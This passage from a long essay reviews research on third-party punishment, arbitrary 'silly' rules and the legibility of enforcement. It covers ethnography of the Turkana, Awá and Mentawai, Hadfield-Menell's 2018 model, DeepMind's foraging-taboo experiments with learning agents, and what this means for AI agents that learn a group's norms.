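The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in 2012 that such experiments give a misleading picture of everyday life. He accepted that people will pay to punish in a laboratory but found little anthropological evidence that small societies sustain cooperation this way. Their usual sanctions, such as gossip, ridicule and avoidance, place very little burden on the people who impose them, and when a sanction is more burdensome, the group tends to organize it so that nobody bears the burden alone. The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby had raised a related doubt, reported in The Psychologist. He argued that our ancestors lived in small groups where everybody knew everybody, so they would rarely have had the chance to punish anonymously.

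A 2019 review, *Punishment*, cautions that most experiments that found more cooperation where punishment was possible had prevented the targets from retaliating. The review also cites a pooled analysis of studies from 18 societies, in which the threat of punishment raised cooperation more in rich, trusting societies than in poor, distrustful ones. The analysis also found signs that studies with favorable results were more likely to be published.

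The best field evidence for third-party enforcement comes from the Turkana, nomadic herders in East Africa who have no central political authority. For *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare* (2011), Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd drew on interviews with 118 men of fighting age about 88 recent raids. A raiding party could include several hundred warriors, most of whom were neither relatives nor close friends. Each man risked death for gains he would share with the rest, and some deserted or hung back. The community punished them with beatings and fines. This closely resembles the joint boycott, because the sanction is public and collective and follows a standard that the whole group recognizes.

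Milder sanctions seem to be more common. In a 2005 paper, the anthropologist Polly Wiessner analyzed 308 conversations among the Ju/'hoansi, who lived mainly by foraging in southern Africa. She described how they disciplined one another through criticism, mockery, pantomime and complaint, and only occasionally through violence. When several people join in the mockery, each of them risks little. Guala's critique therefore weakens the idea of the lone punisher more than it weakens Hadfield and Weingast's account, in which buyers never want to act alone.

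Other cases fit the model less well. *Norm violations and punishments across human societies*, a 2023 comparative study, summarizes Manvir Singh and Zachary Garfield's analysis of 444 verified transgressions among the Mentawai, who grow crops in Indonesia. Singh and Garfield found no evidence that third parties punished offenders. Victims and other aggrieved people demanded the penalties, while outsiders often mediated and helped restore cooperation. In 333 customary court cases that Wiessner studied among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, third parties often played important roles, but mainly in repairing relationships.

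Frank Marlowe's results from the Hadza support the same conclusion. His 2009 paper on the games he ran there is subtitled "second-party punishment, yes; third-party punishment, no". *More 'altruistic' punishment in larger societies*, an earlier paper by Marlowe and his colleagues, reported that third parties punish more in larger societies. If so, enforcement by uninvolved people may be partly a product of large societies, which weakens the argument that such enforcement first made human cooperation possible.

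In their 2026 essay, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell count a group as having third-party punishment if its members let victims retaliate only when the shared scheme permits it. They were not writing about these cases, but Mentawai mediators who back some demands for a penalty and discourage others would meet this definition. The definition is reasonable because a victim whom nobody supports may not dare to demand anything. But it extends the theory well beyond boycotts in which uninvolved people sacrifice something to punish a wrongdoer, and a looser definition is harder to test. The Mentawai evidence gives stronger support to the claim that groups share a classification of wrongs than to the claim that bystanders punish them.

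The difference would affect what an AI agent has to watch for. Among the Turkana, it could learn a lot from how bystanders react. In a society like the Mentawai's, it would have to follow who complains, what they demand, and which demands the mediators accept.

### Why anyone bothers

Even a mild sanction takes some effort or risk, and people who leave the punishing to others still benefit from an orderly community. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* calls this the second-order free-rider problem. People who cooperate but never punish do better than people who cooperate and punish, so punishment should gradually die out, and cooperation with it.

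One explanation is that people simply want to see wrongdoers suffer. The Zurich results support it, because nobody could learn who had punished and the students had no future dealings to protect. Hadfield and Weingast's buyers would have kept their money in that experiment. The laboratory evidence thus supports their premise that people enforce rules on others, but counts against self-interested signalling as the only reason. As Tooby's objection suggests, the students may have been following habits formed in a world where other people usually notice who punishes. This explanation also leaves open how a taste for punishing evolved, since evolution should have worked against people who gave up resources to punish.

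In 1992, Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson suggested another explanation, that people may punish because others will punish them if they don't. In their model, some individuals follow a "moralistic" strategy of complying with a rule, punishing anyone who breaks it, and punishing anyone who fails to punish. Once nearly everyone behaves this way, a free rider gains nothing by leaving the punishment to others.

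If people who fail to punish are themselves to be punished, someone has to punish them, and the same problem arises at each higher level. Joseph Henrich and Boyd showed in 2001 why the problem gets smaller at each level. If people make mistakes one time in ten, others need to punish rule-breaking on one occasion in ten, failure to punish it on about one in a hundred, and failure to punish that failure on about one in a thousand. At a high enough level, people need to punish so rarely that doing so puts them at almost no disadvantage on average, and even a weak tendency to copy the majority is enough to keep them doing it. Punishment at that level then keeps people punishing at the level below, and so on down to the original rule.

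Signalling, the explanation that Hadfield and Weingast prefer, also has some support from evolutionary theory. In a 2010 model by Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles, individuals first signal that they are willing to punish, then punish only if enough others signal too. Because each punisher loses less when more people take part, punishers can survive alongside people who never punish. These explanations are compatible. A Turkana warrior who helps to beat a deserter may be angry, afraid of looking soft and keen to show that the rule still holds, all at once.

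The two accounts differ over which rules can last. Hadfield and Weingast's buyers drop a scheme that stops serving them, so a stable scheme has to offer something to everyone whose help it needs. Boyd and Richerson's moralists can't drop a rule that stops serving them without being punished. *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* therefore has a more surprising result, which is that punishment can sustain any behavior, not only cooperation.

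In a hypothetical group, everyone must wear a heavy hat that causes discomfort worth $1 a week and benefits nobody. Anyone who takes the hat off, or fails to scold someone who does, suffers a penalty worth $5. Each person does better to wear the hat and scold those who don't, although everyone would be better off without the rule. The same reasoning applies to any behavior that is less burdensome than the penalty for refusing it. Boyd and Richerson's result covers rules that are already common and doesn't explain how they become common. Groups with ruinous rules may lose out to other groups over time.

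If people enforce rules largely because they would be punished for not enforcing them (second-order punishment), an AI agent that learned exactly what a community punishes would know how to avoid punishment there. It could not conclude that the rules benefit the community, since real societies enforce many rules with no obvious use.

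## Why arbitrary rules can help a group

Among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon, men smoke their arrow feathers over a fire, although this doesn't seem to make the arrows fly better. *Ontology of the self and material culture* (Hernando, Politis and González Ruibal, 2010) describes the practice, based on fieldwork between 2005 and 2009. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) uses the case to ask why groups enforce rules with no obvious benefit to anyone, and argues that such rules give people frequent, easy chances to see whether others are still willing to enforce rules at all.

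### Silly and important rules

An important rule is one that directly benefits someone else when a person follows it. For example, a driver who keeps to the speed limit makes an accident less likely for others. A silly rule is one that has no direct material effect on anyone else when a person follows it, such as a rule that people must cover their heads in public. A bare head may offend onlookers, who may punish it, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not count offence as a material effect. They chose the word "silly" for its shock value and stress that these rules can mean a great deal to the people who keep them.

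The definition covers more than the name suggests. A rule that motorcyclists must wear helmets would count as silly insofar as it protects only the rider. The definition also depends on an outsider's view of cause and effect, because villagers who believe that breaking a taboo brings disease on everyone would call that taboo important.

Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine, because they shot most of their game with shotguns. Each man makes his arrows, usually 1.4 to 1.7 metres long, to fit his own height and uses only dark feathers. He smokes every part and then keeps the finished arrows warm in smoke, unless he bundles them away in the rafters.

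An AI system could learn arrow-making from these men by inverse reinforcement learning. If it concluded that the goal was an arrow that kills game, it might keep smoking the shafts, since smoke may harden and straighten the wood. But it would stop smoking the feathers, let the arrows go cold, make far fewer of them and use whatever feathers were at hand. The arrows would work, but the Awá would probably object to them. They associate bright feathers with spirits and ancestors, and only women handle them, to make ornaments that men wear in rituals. One man does use bright feathers, on arrows 2.3 metres long. The others mock him, and he is the only man who keeps to himself.

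Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take the mockery as evidence that the Awá treat these practices as rules, not just habits. This evidence is thin because it concerns only one man. The ethnographers described his arrows as "another sign" that he had lost his Awá identity, so the villagers may have mocked them because they already thought of him as an outsider.

### A group that cannot see its own enforcers

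The 2018 model builds on one by Hadfield and Weingast, in which rules hold only if people other than the victim help enforce them. In the 2018 model, everyone knows the rules but not how many others will enforce them.

Each interaction involves two members of the group and an outsider, the scofflaw. The rule at stake is chosen at random, as is which member is the potential victim and which is the bystander. Some members are punishers, who always punish violations when they are bystanders. The rest never do, and nobody changes type. Punishers signal in advance that they will punish, which lowers their payoff by a small amount *c*. The scofflaw obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise. When the rule is important, the victim gains *R* if the scofflaw obeys and loses *R* if he doesn't. When it is silly, the victim gains and loses nothing, but both members still see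 whether the other is a punisher.

Before each interaction, members can quit the group for a guaranteed payoff of zero. Ignoring signalling costs, staying is worthwhile only if more than half of bystanders are punishers. Members estimate this share using Bayes' rule, which in this model amounts to counting. Someone whose belief is Beta(*α*, *β*) reasons as if they had already met *α* punishers and *β* non-punishers, and expects the next bystander to be a punisher with probability *α*/(*α* + *β*). Anyone who quits learns nothing more about the group, so they never have a reason to return.

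The density *d* is the share of interactions that silly rules govern. Silly interactions come on top of the important ones, so at *d* = 0.8 a period with five important interactions also contains 20 silly ones. Because each interaction now takes up less of the period, members should discount the future less from one interaction to the next. If *γ* is the weight of the next interaction relative to the present one when there are no silly rules, the adjusted weight is

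*γ*_*d* = 1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *γ*).

With *γ* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.8, the adjusted weight is 0.98. Discounting over five interactions at 0.98 is about the same as discounting over one at 0.9, so the expected value of all future important interactions stays the same.

The member in the table starts with a Beta(2, 2) belief about the share of punishers, which is symmetric around one half. In both columns, four-fifths of the people the member meets are punishers.

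| | No silly rules | Density 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Important interactions | 5 | 5 |
| All interactions | 25 − 20 = 5 | 25 |
| Punishers met | 4 | 20 |
| Belief afterwards | Beta(6, 3) | Beta(22, 7) |
| Estimated share of punishers | 67% | 76% |
| Standard deviation | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Chance that punishers are a minority | 14% | 0.2% |

The member has taken the same five risks in both cases, but with silly rules can be almost certain that the group is worth staying in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a term from robotics and say that silly rules make a normative system more legible, meaning that an observer can more easily tell from people's conduct whether the group enforces its rules. A follow-up paper, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), compares legibility to the "clarity" that Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton recommended in cooperative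 strategies in the 1980s.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if signalling is free, the value of perfect information goes to zero as *d* approaches 1. This value is the average amount a member would gain from knowing the true share of punishers. In the proof, a member watches 1/√(1 − *d*) interactions and then decides permanently whether to stay. At *d* = 0.99, the member watches ten interactions, of which on average 0.1 are important. At *d* = 0.9999, the member watches a hundred, of which on average 0.01 are important. As density rises, the member therefore sees more interactions at less risk, and in the limit decides as well as someone who knew the true share from the start.

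However, punishers lose something each time they signal. Suppose *R* is 1 and 60% of members are punishers. A victim then gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average from an important interaction, and since each member is the victim half the time, membership is worth 0.1 per important interaction. At *d* = 0.95, a punisher signals 20 times for each important interaction. If a punisher loses 0.02 per signal, the total loss is 0.4, or four times what membership is worth. If the loss per signal is 0.0005, the total is only 0.01. The paper is inconsistent about whether punishers bear this loss in every interaction or only as bystanders, and these totals would be half as large in the second case. Either way, many silly rules are worth having only if people lose very little by enforcing them.

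### False alarms and real declines

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then simulated groups of 100 members, with 1,000 groups for each combination of signalling cost and density. Their chart covers 40 densities between 0 and 0.95.

In the first groups studied, 60% of members were punishers and everyone was confident of this, with a starting belief of Beta(30, 20). Silly rules only did harm in these groups, because members who already know that enforcement is reliable gain nothing from further evidence of it. At a signalling cost of 0.02, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly, while those with the fewest kept their size throughout.

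The next simulations tested how groups respond to a false alarm. The true share of punishers was still 60%, but the members' belief was now Beta(1.2, 0.8), which gives the same estimate with hardly any confidence. Meeting a single non-punisher lowers that estimate from 60% to 40%, but would lower a confident member's only to 59%. A few unlucky meetings can therefore persuade people to leave a group that is still good for them. When signalling reduced payoffs only slightly, about 75% of the groups with a density of 0.9 still existed after 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. The low-density groups that survived had lost most of their members. The advantage of high density is real but modest, because a group counted as surviving if it had two members left, and even the dense groups shrank considerably.

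Finally, the share of punishers actually fell to 40%, and belief was again Beta(1.2, 0.8). Membership now did people more harm than good. Most high-density groups collapsed within a few time steps, while low-density groups took much longer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the faster collapse adaptability, because members stopped losing sooner. That is reasonable if people can leave for something better, as the model assumes. But a quick collapse could be a disaster for villagers with nowhere to go, and the model doesn't let members restore enforcement instead of leaving.

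Wynn and colleagues, who include Hadfield, have since described silly rules as "essential to the stability of the normative system". The simulations support the weaker claim that silly rules help when they take very little effort to enforce and people have become unsure of one another.

### Where the model is open to doubt

All the extra information in the model comes from extra interactions. If silly interactions took the place of important ones, members would see no more bystanders than before and would have fewer chances to benefit from the group. Some silly rules seem to take almost no time, because people can notice a neighbour's clothes, and the looks others give him, while doing something else. But Awá arrow-making takes up much of the working day, time the men could otherwise spend hunting or gathering.

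The model also leaves out the burden of following silly rules. Only the scofflaw has to obey rules, and he isn't a member of the group. The cost *c* is the cost of showing that one will punish. In a real group, the same people enforce and follow the rules, and a rule that is easy to enforce may be very hard to follow. The simulations therefore probably overstate how many silly rules a group can sustain.

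Treating people as fixed types simplifies the mathematics, but it leaves out the question Hadfield and Weingast set out to answer, which was why anyone would enforce a rule. In their model, a buyer who expects others to stop boycotting will stop too. If real people behave like this, a mistaken belief that enforcement is failing can make it fail, because members who doubt one another stop punishing. Silly rules might prevent this by giving members early evidence that others will punish violations. They might also make matters worse, because everyone would see a run of unpunished dress-code violations. The fixed-type model can't show which effect is larger. In the later foraging experiments, agents have to learn whether to punish.

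The most doubtful assumption is that someone who enforces a silly rule will enforce an important one too. The model builds this in by having punishers punish every violation. But teasing a man about his feathers is safe and may even be fun, while confronting a thief is dangerous. In the example in the table, the member with silly rules gives each of the 20 silly interactions the same weight as each of the five important ones. If willingness to tease were unrelated to willingness to confront thieves, those 20 interactions would be worthless as evidence, and the member's 0.2% estimate of the chance that punishers are a minority would be badly overconfident. Some connection is plausible, because a person who cares what the neighbours think has a reason to enforce both kinds of rule, but the simulations cannot measure how strong it is in real communities.

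### Markers of membership and proof of commitment

Arbitrary rules may exist for other reasons. One long-standing idea is that they mark who belongs to a group, so that people can recognize others who share their expectations. This idea fits the Awá well. Hernando and colleagues concluded that neither function nor symbolism alone could explain arrow-making, and that it was inseparable from what it meant to be an Awá man. On this account, the feathers give onlookers information about the man who made the arrow, whereas on the legibility account the useful information is about the people who see the arrow and either mock him or let it pass.

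People may also follow burdensome rules to prove their commitment. *Why aren't we all hutterites* credits William Irons with the theory that religious ritual is a "hard-to-fake" sign of commitment to a group. Suppose that belonging to a commune is worth $200 a year and joining requires giving up $500 of possessions. Someone who plans to stay for ten years will accept, but someone who plans to live off the others for a year and leave will not. Henrich lists firewalking, ritual scarification and animal sacrifice among the displays that researchers have linked to commitment.

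The two accounts disagree about how burdensome an arbitrary rule should be. A rule that tests commitment has to be burdensome, or freeloaders would follow it too, whereas one that makes enforcement legible works best when it is as easy to follow as possible. Spending four hours a day making arrows looks more like a test of commitment, while a greeting or a dress code could easily make enforcement legible.

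*Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) is the best-known test of the commitment theory. It uses historical records of the taboos, rituals and other demands that 83 American communes imposed on their members in the nineteenth century. Communes are a good test case because they fail if too many members stop working. Religious communes that demanded more of their members lasted longer, but there was no such pattern among secular communes.

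Neither theory easily explains the difference. Giving up possessions should deter freeloaders whether or not a commune's members believe in God, and members of a secular commune can watch one another enforce a dress code as well as members of a religious one can. John Shaver, Richard Sosis and colleagues later found that differences in what fraternities demanded of members did not explain differences in trust. They suggest in their abstract that secular groups lack repeated rituals tied to supernatural beliefs. If so, costly rules may strengthen a group only when its members already regard them as sacred.

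Even the religious result may not carry over to modern groups. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone*, followed 454 modern communes from 1995 to 2000, during which 85 disbanded. Of the religious communes, 86% survived, compared with 78% of the others. But among the 233 communes with complete data, religion had no significant effect once they took account of size, age, land ownership and other factors, which is a good reason to distrust simple comparisons between religious and secular communes. Joining fees, income sharing and a rural location, their rough measures of strictness, had no significant effect either. However, these are poor stand-ins for arbitrary rules about food or clothing, and the directory that supplied the data left out traditional monasteries and Hutterite colonies, which are among the strictest communities in the country.

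Silly rules may also persist without any benefit, since second-order punishment could sustain even the rule about heavy hats. How common they are is therefore weak evidence that they help groups. Stronger evidence would be that groups with many silly rules that are easy to follow recover better from a crisis of confidence than similar groups with few.

### Errors an AI system could make

Whatever explains silly rules, an AI system that treats every enforced rule alike will make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe two. First, the system may assume that all rules are equally likely to vary from place to place. After learning one country's dress code and speed limits, it would be too confident that the next country has the same dress code and not confident enough that it has speed limits. Second, the system may assume that all rules matter equally. This does little harm on an ordinary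 day, but in an emergency, when nobody can keep every rule, the system would break safety rules as readily as rules of etiquette.

They propose that the system distinguish silly rules from important ones and give up the silly ones first. The system can't tell them apart from sanctions alone, since a group may punish a breach of etiquette harshly. It would also need to know what harms people, and it might still disagree with the community about that. An Awá elder, for example, could well think that offending the ancestors was the greater danger.

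The explanations lead to different advice on whether an AI agent should follow silly rules. If the rules help people see whether a group enforces its norms, people would benefit from agents that visibly support the rules. If they mark membership, an agent that follows them may seem to be posing as a member. If they prove commitment, an agent that can fast or work all night without discomfort doesn't prove its commitment by doing so.

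Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask what would happen if large numbers of AI agents, such as self-driving cars, joined a human group and ignored its silly rules. In their model, the effect could be worse than having fewer silly rules. Suppose a group has 80 people, 60% of whom are punishers, and 20 AI agents that enforce important rules but not silly ones. If someone breaks an important rule, 68 of the 100 bystanders will protect the victim, but only 48 will react when someone breaks a silly rule. A person who judged the group by its silly rules would conclude that punishers were in the minority and would leave, even though the group was safer than before the agents arrived.

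## Arbitrary rules in a simulated foraging game

In the 2018 model, each member of a simulated group is permanently a punisher or a non-punisher, and none has to learn how to punish. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) instead uses agents that start with no knowledge and learn by trial and error. The agents forage for berries, one kind of which is poisonous. Groups got much better at avoiding the poisonous berries when their members could profit from punishing anyone who ate them. More surprisingly, for part of their training, groups earned even more when a harmless berry was also taboo.

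Raphael Köster and Joel Leibo, who led the work at DeepMind, wrote the paper with Hadfield, Hadfield-Menell and two others. In a January 2022 DeepMind blog post with the same title, Köster and colleagues explained why they used a game rather than the payoff tables of game theory. A player in a payoff table punishes by picking an option, whereas an agent in the game has to notice an offender, catch up with it and aim, and it gets better at this with practice.

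### The game

The world is a grid of 33 by 12 squares. Each agent sees only a 15-by-15 patch around itself, as coloured pixels. Eight agents play at a time for 1,000 steps. At each step, an agent can move, turn or fire a beam at a nearby agent. Berries of 24 colours grow back so quickly that the agents hardly compete for them. A berry is normally worth 4 points, but pink berries are poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent eats one, every berry it eats is worth only 1 point.

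An agent that hits another with the beam normally loses 20 points, and the target loses 35. An agent that eats a taboo berry becomes marked, which changes its colour on the other agents' screens. Anyone who hits a marked agent still loses 20 points but collects the 35 that the target loses. The net gain of 15 points is almost as much as an agent gets from eating four berries. The hit also removes the mark.

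Köster and colleagues compared three versions of the game. In the first, no berry is taboo, so hitting anyone wastes points. In the second, only the poisonous berry is taboo. In the third, the poisonous berry and one harmless berry are both taboo, and eating either produces the same mark.

These payoffs reward accurate punishment. If a share *p* of an agent's hits land on marked agents, punishing is profitable when 15*p* > 20(1 − *p*), that is, when more than 57% of the hits are correct. The payoffs also make taboos easy to enforce. Eating a harmless taboo berry earns 4 points but risks losing 35, so it stops being worthwhile once the chance of being punished exceeds about 11%.

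The agents begin without any of this information. Each has its own neural network, which starts with random settings that training adjusts to earn the agent more points. Each population has 12 agents, and eight of them play in any one game. Köster and colleagues trained 15 populations on each of the two versions with taboos.

### Why a taboo helps against poison

An agent learning alone to avoid the pink berry faces what computer scientists call a credit-assignment problem, which means working out which earlier action caused a later gain or loss. If the agent eats a berry every ten steps, including a pink one at step 100, it will have eaten about ten others by the time the poison takes effect at step 200. It then loses 3 points on each of its next 80 berries, or 240 points, with nothing to connect the loss to the pink one. A 35-point punishment a few steps after the mistake is much easier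 to learn from, even though the loss is much smaller.

A marked agent cannot see its own mark, so agents can learn that a berry is taboo only from what other agents do to them. An April 2021 draft of *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* explains that an agent that saw itself change colour could solve the problem trivially.

People face similar problems with food. The first version of the paper, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, gives the example of Latin American communities where cooks add a handful of ash to maize. The ash helps the body absorb niacin, a vitamin. People who don't get enough of it eventually develop pellagra, which can be fatal. The cooks usually can't explain the practice except as tradition, but they still benefit from it.

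### What the groups learned, and when

| | No taboo | Poison taboo only | Poison and silly taboos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits on unmarked agents | Drop fastest | Drop early | Start higher, then drop |
| Hits on marked agents | Impossible | Rise, then fall | Rise higher, then fall |
| Taboo berries eaten | None exist | Fall | Start higher, end lower |
| Time spent poisoned | Does not fall | Falls | Falls faster and further |
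| Group's earnings | Lowest after early training | Higher | Highest in mid-training |

Agents first stopped hitting unmarked agents, because they lost points for it. They then got better at hitting marked ones. They began to avoid taboo berries only after that, because eating them was rarely punished until others could punish reliably. Groups with two taboos ate more taboo berries early on than groups with one, because there were twice as many to eat, but later they ate fewer in total.

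Training lasted about a billion steps, which Köster and colleagues divided into ten equal periods. Groups with the silly taboo earned significantly more than groups with only the poison taboo in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, roughly 300 million to 600 million steps. The test result for the fourth period implies a large gap, about 1.4 standard deviations. The sixth-period result is weaker and is no longer significant after correcting for ten comparisons. The 2020 version places the same advantage in the third to fifth periods.

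The advantage in earnings then faded, although groups with the silly taboo kept avoiding the poison better. One reason is enforcement, since each correct hit takes 20 points from the group as a whole, about what a poisoned agent loses on seven berries. The 2020 paper suggests that agents may also have avoided poison partly by moving more slowly, which would mean eating less. And once the groups with one taboo had learned to punish well, there was probably little more to learn from a second.

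The 2020 paper also reports that some groups with only the poison taboo relapsed into hitting unmarked agents, which lost the group 55 points per hit. No group with the silly taboo relapsed this way. That could be a real benefit of the silly taboo, but such relapses are common in this kind of training, and the published paper doesn't discuss them.

### Practice and information

Köster and colleagues attribute the result to a difference between enforcing rules and obeying them. Agents use the same skill to chase and hit a marked agent whichever berry it ate, but they have to learn to avoid each taboo colour separately. A second taboo therefore gives them more offenders to practise on, which also helps them enforce the first taboo. As punishment becomes quicker and more certain, offenders more easily connect it with the berry they have just eaten.

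Some of the evidence for this explanation is correlational. Among the 15 populations with only the poison taboo, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the second fifth. The correlation was −0.79, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Among populations with both taboos, it was −0.39, which could easily be chance in so small a sample. Those populations all punished a lot early on, so they differed less from one another.

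To see what individual agents had learned, the researchers saved copies of them at 20 points in training. They put each copy in an otherwise empty room with one berry or one marked agent, and counted the steps it took to approach, up to 30. Agents trained with both taboos learned sooner to punish the marked agent and to avoid the pink berry. This rules out that they avoided poison only because of what the agents around them were doing. It doesn't prove that practice at punishing was the cause, since a second taboo may also, for example, teach agents to pay more attention to the colours of berries.

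Practice is a different benefit from the information that silly rules provide in the 2018 model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, and different rules are suited to each. If a stranger covers his head because a stern neighbour is watching, an onlooker learns something about the neighbour, even though nobody has broken the rule or practised punishing. A rule provides practice only if people often break it and enforcing it resembles enforcing a useful rule. Practice should matter most in a group that is still learning, which fits the advantage in the middle of training.

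### How much depends on the design

The most important feature of the design is that the game automatically marks offenders. In real life, a bystander has to recognize a violation before punishing it, and that takes different knowledge for each rule. Someone who can spot the wrong kind of arrow feather may not know what a dishonest trade looks like. The automatic mark therefore exaggerates how far skill at enforcement carries over from one rule to another. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built agents that have to learn to recognize violations themselves.

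The game also makes all punishment equally hard. Köster and colleagues say the beam could stand for something as mild as a raised eyebrow, but raising an eyebrow doesn't require chasing the offender, so there is less to practise. The practice argument is stronger for sanctions that take skill or coordination, such as confronting a thief, but silly rules rarely give people practice at those.

The poison taboo would not count as an important rule under the 2018 definition, because an agent that avoids the pink berry protects only itself. In the 2022 paper, a rule is "important" roughly if it directly affects welfare, including that of the person who follows it. The change matters because the beam is the game's only temptation to gain at another's expense. The taboo helps agents that don't know the berry is poisonous, whereas the seller in Hadfield and Weingast's model knows what cheating does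 to Ann and Ben. A silly rule might also help a group deter cheats like the seller, but this experiment didn't test that.

The study also did not test whether the second rule had to be silly. If a second poisonous berry were taboo, agents would get the same extra practice and also avoid a real danger. The finding is therefore about having more rules to enforce. A silly rule has an advantage only when a group has no useful rules left to add, or when the useful ones come up too rarely to provide practice.

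Some of the settings favoured the result. In the 2020 paper, the researchers varied the number of players from six to ten, and the benefit of the silly taboo was largest with eight, the number used in the main experiment. They also varied the number of berry colours from 16 to 28 and the poison's delay from 50 to 150 steps. As they had predicted, the benefit tended to be larger when the poison was harder to identify, but it didn't rise steadily with any of the three settings. The published paper omits these tests.

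The training method made the poison especially hard to identify. The networks learned from stretches of play 100 steps long, and the poison took 100 steps to work, so no stretch contained both a pink berry and its effect. An agent could still have linked the two indirectly, through its estimates of future reward. But agents trained on longer stretches might have needed the taboo less, and the silly rule even less.

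Finally, all the agents in a population start as beginners. A child, by contrast, grows up among adults who already know how to enforce the rules, and so gets prompt and reliable correction. The game is a better model of a new group whose members all have to learn at once, which may describe a population of newly deployed AI agents.

### Where rules and enforcers come from

Köster and colleagues say they did not show how rules arise or why anyone enforces them. They decided which berries were taboo and made correct punishment profitable, whereas the students in Zurich had to give up money to punish. They compare their set-up to medieval Iceland, where anyone could take an outlaw's property. The comparison fits the payoffs well, but most everyday sanctions bring the punisher no material gain.

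*Altared Environments* (2024), a workshop paper that extends the experiment, gives some idea of how much such payoffs matter. In it, sixteen agents plant berries, which ripen fastest when most are the same colour. When a hidden rule rewarded agents for hitting those who had planted the wrong colour, more than 95% of the berries ended up matching. When hitting others brought neither gain nor loss, the agents never settled on a colour. But the second version had no rule, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the rule.

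Outside a simulation, the reward for punishing would have to come from another source, such as second-order punishment or reputation. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) recreated an experiment in which people had placed more trust in those who punished selfishness at their own expense. With language models playing the participants, 64.8% punished a selfish player when others would find out and 48.9% when they would not. These percentages depend heavily on the set-up, since every agent punished when the researchers left out the descriptions that gave each one a distinct personality. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* offers a simpler explanation, that people find unfamiliar conduct unpleasant and are less friendly to anyone who engages in it. On that view, people can do much of their enforcement without a concept of a rule, as the agents in the foraging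 game did.

Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025) showed in *Norms emerge through iterated learning* that a group can at first think an action merely unwise and, over several generations, come to see it as forbidden and punishable. A warning about a berry that makes people ill could become a taboo in this way. A mistaken warning about a harmless berry could too, which would give the group a silly rule whether or not the group benefited from it.

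Silly rules may also accumulate because nothing removes them. *The emergence of division of labour through decentralized social sanctioning* (2023) describes simulated groups whose sanctioning rules evolved. In the simplest environment, groups ended up with more than eight rules on average when complexity carried no penalty, and with a single rule when it did. Both reached the highest possible payoff, so the extra rules did not improve payoffs there.

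### Evidence from people

The agents in the foraging game obey a rule only if they expect to lose points by breaking it. By contrast, *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports online experiments with 14,034 people. In the basic version, 55–70% of participants followed an arbitrary rule that left them worse off, although they were alone and anonymous and breaking it hurt nobody. Human groups therefore don't have to wait for skilled enforcers before most members comply. The participants may have been following habits they learned from earlier sanctions, but if so, those habits had already carried over to a new rule, whereas in the game compliance is supposed to be the part that doesn't carry over.

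It is less clear whether people who practise enforcing one rule get better at enforcing others. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026) examines whether people who watch others punish some violations infer general rules of enforcement and apply them to new violations. That concerns whether people know how to respond to a violation, whereas the agents in the game practised carrying out the response. A direct test would give some groups of people an extra, pointless rule to enforce and measure whether they became quicker to enforce a useful one. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 silly rules to test language models, but it tests whether a newcomer can infer a rule, not whether enforcing the rule improves a group.

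If enforcement is a general skill, it will work for harmful rules too. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (Abbink et al., 2017), people played a game in which every contribution to a common fund left both the contributor and the group worse off. Contributions rose when players could punish one another. The foraging agents would presumably also enforce a taboo on the most nourishing berry, since hitting a marked agent earns 15 points whatever that agent has eaten.

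## Agents that learn what a group approves of

In the foraging game, the researchers decided which berries were taboo, but an agent that joins an unfamiliar group has to find out what the group forbids. It may only be able to observe who gets punished, or somebody may announce the rule. If several people announce different rules, the agent also has to work out which of them the group obeys. Researchers simulated each of these situations between 2021 and 2024.

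### Learning from punishments alone

Vinitsky and colleagues, a DeepMind team that included Köster and Leibo, built agents that learn what their group disapproves of from a public record of who punished whom. They used punishments rather than rewards as the shared signal because companies may not want to reveal what their agents are rewarded for, and people cannot publish their own rewards. Both people and machines can still show disapproval, as when a human driver and a self-driving car honk at each other.

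The agents learn as follows.

1. Whenever one agent is close enough to hit another with its beam, the simulation records what the first agent saw and whether it fired. A hit counts as disapproval, and holding fire counts as approval. Every agent receives the whole record.
2. Each agent trains its own classifier on the record. The classifier is a neural network that takes a single image of a scene and estimates the probability that an agent seeing it would fire.
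3. The agent's decision-making network receives the classifier's verdict, which is "disapproved" if the probability is at least 0.5.
4. If the agent then fires, it earns a bonus *α* when the verdict was "disapproved" and loses *β* when it was not. Holding fire brings neither.
5. The agent learns by trial and error to maximize its points plus these bonuses, which includes learning to avoid other agents' beams.

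The researchers therefore supply a motive to punish whatever the group punishes, but not a list of offences.

Counting inaction as approval would be risky outside a simulation. Under this scheme, the AI Village agents would have taken every unanswered thank-you email as a sign to carry on. The simulation also assumes that everyone knows what counts as a sanction, but a honk, for example, may be only a warning.

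### Good norms and second-best ones

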